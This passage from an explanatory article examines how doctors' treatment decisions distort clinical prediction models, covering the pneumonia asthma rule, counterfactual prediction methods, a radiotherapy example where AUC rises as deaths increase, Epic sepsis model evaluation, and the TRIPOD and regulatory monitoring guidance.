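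If there were asthmatics whom every doctor admitted, the PORT data also could not have shown how they would have fared at home. The asthma rule would have put these patients in the most danger, because a hospital using a model with that rule might have sent such patients home for the first time.

### Models that try to ignore past treatment

Saria's group at Johns Hopkins University approached the problem through machine learning. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) explains that when doctors consistently rescue a group of high-risk patients, a program learns to give those patients' symptoms a low score, which is the general form of the asthma problem. The paper cites the Pneumonia Severity Index as one example of a score trained on deaths.

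They measured the damage in a simulated disease. A patient's temperature and white blood cell count each move up and down a scale of ten steps, and she dies if either reaches the tenth. Doctors may treat her between the sixth and ninth steps, which brings her back to a harmless level. With no treatment in the training or test data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.974. When doctors in the training data treated high temperatures with a probability of 0.3 and nobody in the test data was treated, the AUC fell to 0.769. With the same training data, it was 0.510, barely better than guessing, when doctors in the test data treated high white cell counts instead.

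Dyagilev and Saria's alternative learns from comparisons of patient states instead of from deaths. Doctors, or rules taken from clinical guidelines, determine which of two states is worse, and the program learns a score that puts the states in the same order. In the simulation, its AUC was at least 0.973 under every pattern of treatment. However, the test favored the method because the rule that ordered the states matched how the simulated disease worked.

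A score like this would probably not have learned the asthma rule. If the Pittsburgh doctors had been asked to compare two pneumonia patients who differed only in asthma, they would presumably have said that the one with asthma was worse off. The score would then reflect their belief about asthma, as an additive model does after someone edits its asthma term. It would also only rank patients, without giving a risk to compare with 1%.

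In 2017, Schulam and Saria acknowledged that Caruana and colleagues had shown how to repair a model by hand, but argued that the underlying problem was training models to predict outcomes under whatever treatment policy had produced the data. Their model represents treatments explicitly, so it can predict what would happen without them. They tested it on simulated patients, using a single health measurement tracked over 24 hours. At 12 hours, the model had to predict which patients would deteriorate without further treatment. The table compares the AUCs of this model with those of a similar one trained in the usual way.

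| Treatment policy in the training data | Usual training | Treatments represented |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| Policy B | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Policy C, which violates the conditions | 0.806 | 0.829 |

Switching from policy A to policy B changed the usual model's score for the same patient by an average of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other model's by 0.001. Under policy C, both models became unreliable. The pneumonia data would be like the data from policy C if doctors in the 78 hospitals chose asthmatics for intensive care because of how hard the patients were working to breathe, and nobody recorded it.

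Schulam and Saria also reject the simple remedy of training only on untreated patients, because doctors chose which patients went untreated. In the invented hospital, that remedy gives the 15% figure.

The researchers then moved from simulations to real intensive care records. They trained and tested the model on 428 patients with signs of kidney failure and had it predict how a blood value would have changed if dialysis had stopped early. The predicted curves looked reasonable, but the researchers could not check them as they had in the simulations, because the patients had continued dialysis.

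### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

Courts face the same difficulty when they decide whether to release defendants before trial. They can see whether released defendants are arrested again, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Lakkaraju and others called this the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

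The PORT study's estimate of savings assumed that 132 patients treated in hospital would have done as well at home. If going home had raised their risk of a dire outcome by only two percentage points, two or three more of them would have had one.

Researchers have since developed ways to test predictions under a stated treatment. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for a single treatment decision with a yes-or-no outcome. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) extends the approach to treatments that continue over time and to outcomes such as the time until death. It cites a review in which none of 13 studies that made such predictions had tested them.

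Their method builds a test set in which everyone appears to have followed the chosen treatment. It excludes a patient's data from the moment she departs from that treatment and gives more weight to the remaining patients who resemble her. The weights must come from the test data, because doctors may have chosen treatments differently there than in the training data. Researchers can then compare predicted and observed risks, or calculate a version of the AUC, much as they would for an ordinary model.

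A simpler test looks only at the patients who happened to receive the treatment. The model that gives every asthmatic a 19.5% risk under ordinary care predicts 19.5 deaths among the 100 who received it, but 15 died, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. A researcher might then wrongly lower its prediction to 15%. With the weights of 7.75 and 19, the 15 deaths among 100 patients become 195 among 1,000, which matches the model's prediction.

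The weighted test depends on the same conditions as the model. If nobody had recorded severity, both would give 15% and be wrong by the same amount. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless there is good reason to think the records contain what the doctors acted on.

### A rising AUC and more deaths

A model's accuracy can also mislead once doctors start using it. In the asthma case, the harm lowers the model's AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the harm raises the AUC when doctors withhold a useful treatment from patients with the worst outlook. More of those patients die, as the model predicted, so its ranking looks better than before.

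Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it gives the treatment only to those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumors, because such patients have tended to live longer. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors, so the hospital stops giving it to the patients who benefit most.

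With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy has no effect on the slow-growing tumors.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

For a model that sorts patients into just two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors it placed in the better group and the share of deaths it placed in the worse one. Before the change, both shares were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) had slow-growing tumors and 80 of the 120 patients who died (67%) had fast-growing ones, so the AUC rose to 0.71. Twenty more people died, but a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the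 model had improved.

Comparing predicted with actual survival would show that something had changed, since the model expected 40 of the patients with fast-growing tumors to survive and only 20 did. But a new treatment that saved 20 extra patients would have made the predictions equally wrong in the other direction, so someone would still have to ask what doctors had changed and for which patients.

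The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues assumes that the hospital treated either everyone or no one before using the model. In their simulations, using a model could harm patients while its AUC rose, even without extreme treatment effects or a treatment that worked much better in one group than in the other. A pneumonia model could cause such harm if intensive care beds were scarce and a hospital reserved them for the patients most likely to survive. The asthma rule would then favor asthmatics, and the patients who lost their beds would be those the model had already rated as likely to die.

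### Sepsis scores that follow the doctor

Doctors' decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. The Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in US hospitals, calculates a score from a patient's electronic record every 20 minutes to warn staff of sepsis. Its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model can end up predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspects.

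Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had acted. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

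| Predictions counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the strictest test, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. An AUC of 0.87 would have impressed a buyer, but most of it came from predictions that gave doctors no new information.

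Reliance on the doctors' orders explains only part of the fall in AUC. Earlier prediction is harder even without that reliance, because the records contain less information. Sepsis patients' records contained a median of 22 orders when treatment began, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, which suggests that the orders mattered, but more than half of the loss might have occurred without them.

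The way the researchers scored each stay may also have contributed. They used the highest score a patient received before the cut-off, so a patient who spent four days in hospital without sepsis could have had many more chances of a high score than one whose doctor ordered a blood culture after three hours. Lichtner lists this as one of three common methods in sepsis prediction research. The other two are to test a single prediction made at a fixed time before onset and to test predictions continuously. A hospital comparing two published AUCs would need to know which method produced each.

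These models may also be trained to predict the wrong moment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 8.8) before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models use as the onset. A model that correctly predicted this onset five hours ahead would therefore give its warning, on average, two hours after the clinicians would have started treatment.

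The pneumonia models could have steered doctors away from patients who needed care, whereas the Epic model mostly flagged cases that doctors had already noticed. Its alerts are therefore likely to waste doctors' attention without helping them find the cases they have missed.

### Reporting rules and monitoring

Reporting guidelines for prediction models still only partly address treatment. The TRIPOD reporting checklist included an item on the treatments patients had received, "if relevant". Van Geloven and colleagues complained in 2020 that it offered hardly any other advice on treatment. Its 2024 successor, TRIPOD+AI, which covers models built with regression or machine learning, also includes how researchers handled those treatments. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies.

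The Pittsburgh project would have had trouble meeting a requirement to describe treatment, because none of its 46 variables recorded treatment. Even a full description wouldn't determine which risk a model predicts. Van Geloven and colleagues want researchers to choose that risk in advance, separately for each treatment that matters to the decision. A pneumonia model, for instance, could leave the choice of antibiotic to current practice but would have to specify whether the patient is treated at home or in hospital.

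Regulators have concentrated on monitoring models after they go into use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency and found that the recommended monitoring centers on predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, such monitoring could show AUC rising from 0.60 to 0.71 and give no reason to intervene. The reviewers would prefer that hospitals track treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, and ideally run a trial that gives only some caregivers, chosen at random, access to the model. The 20 extra deaths would then appear as a difference in mortality between patients whose caregivers had the model and patients whose caregivers did not.
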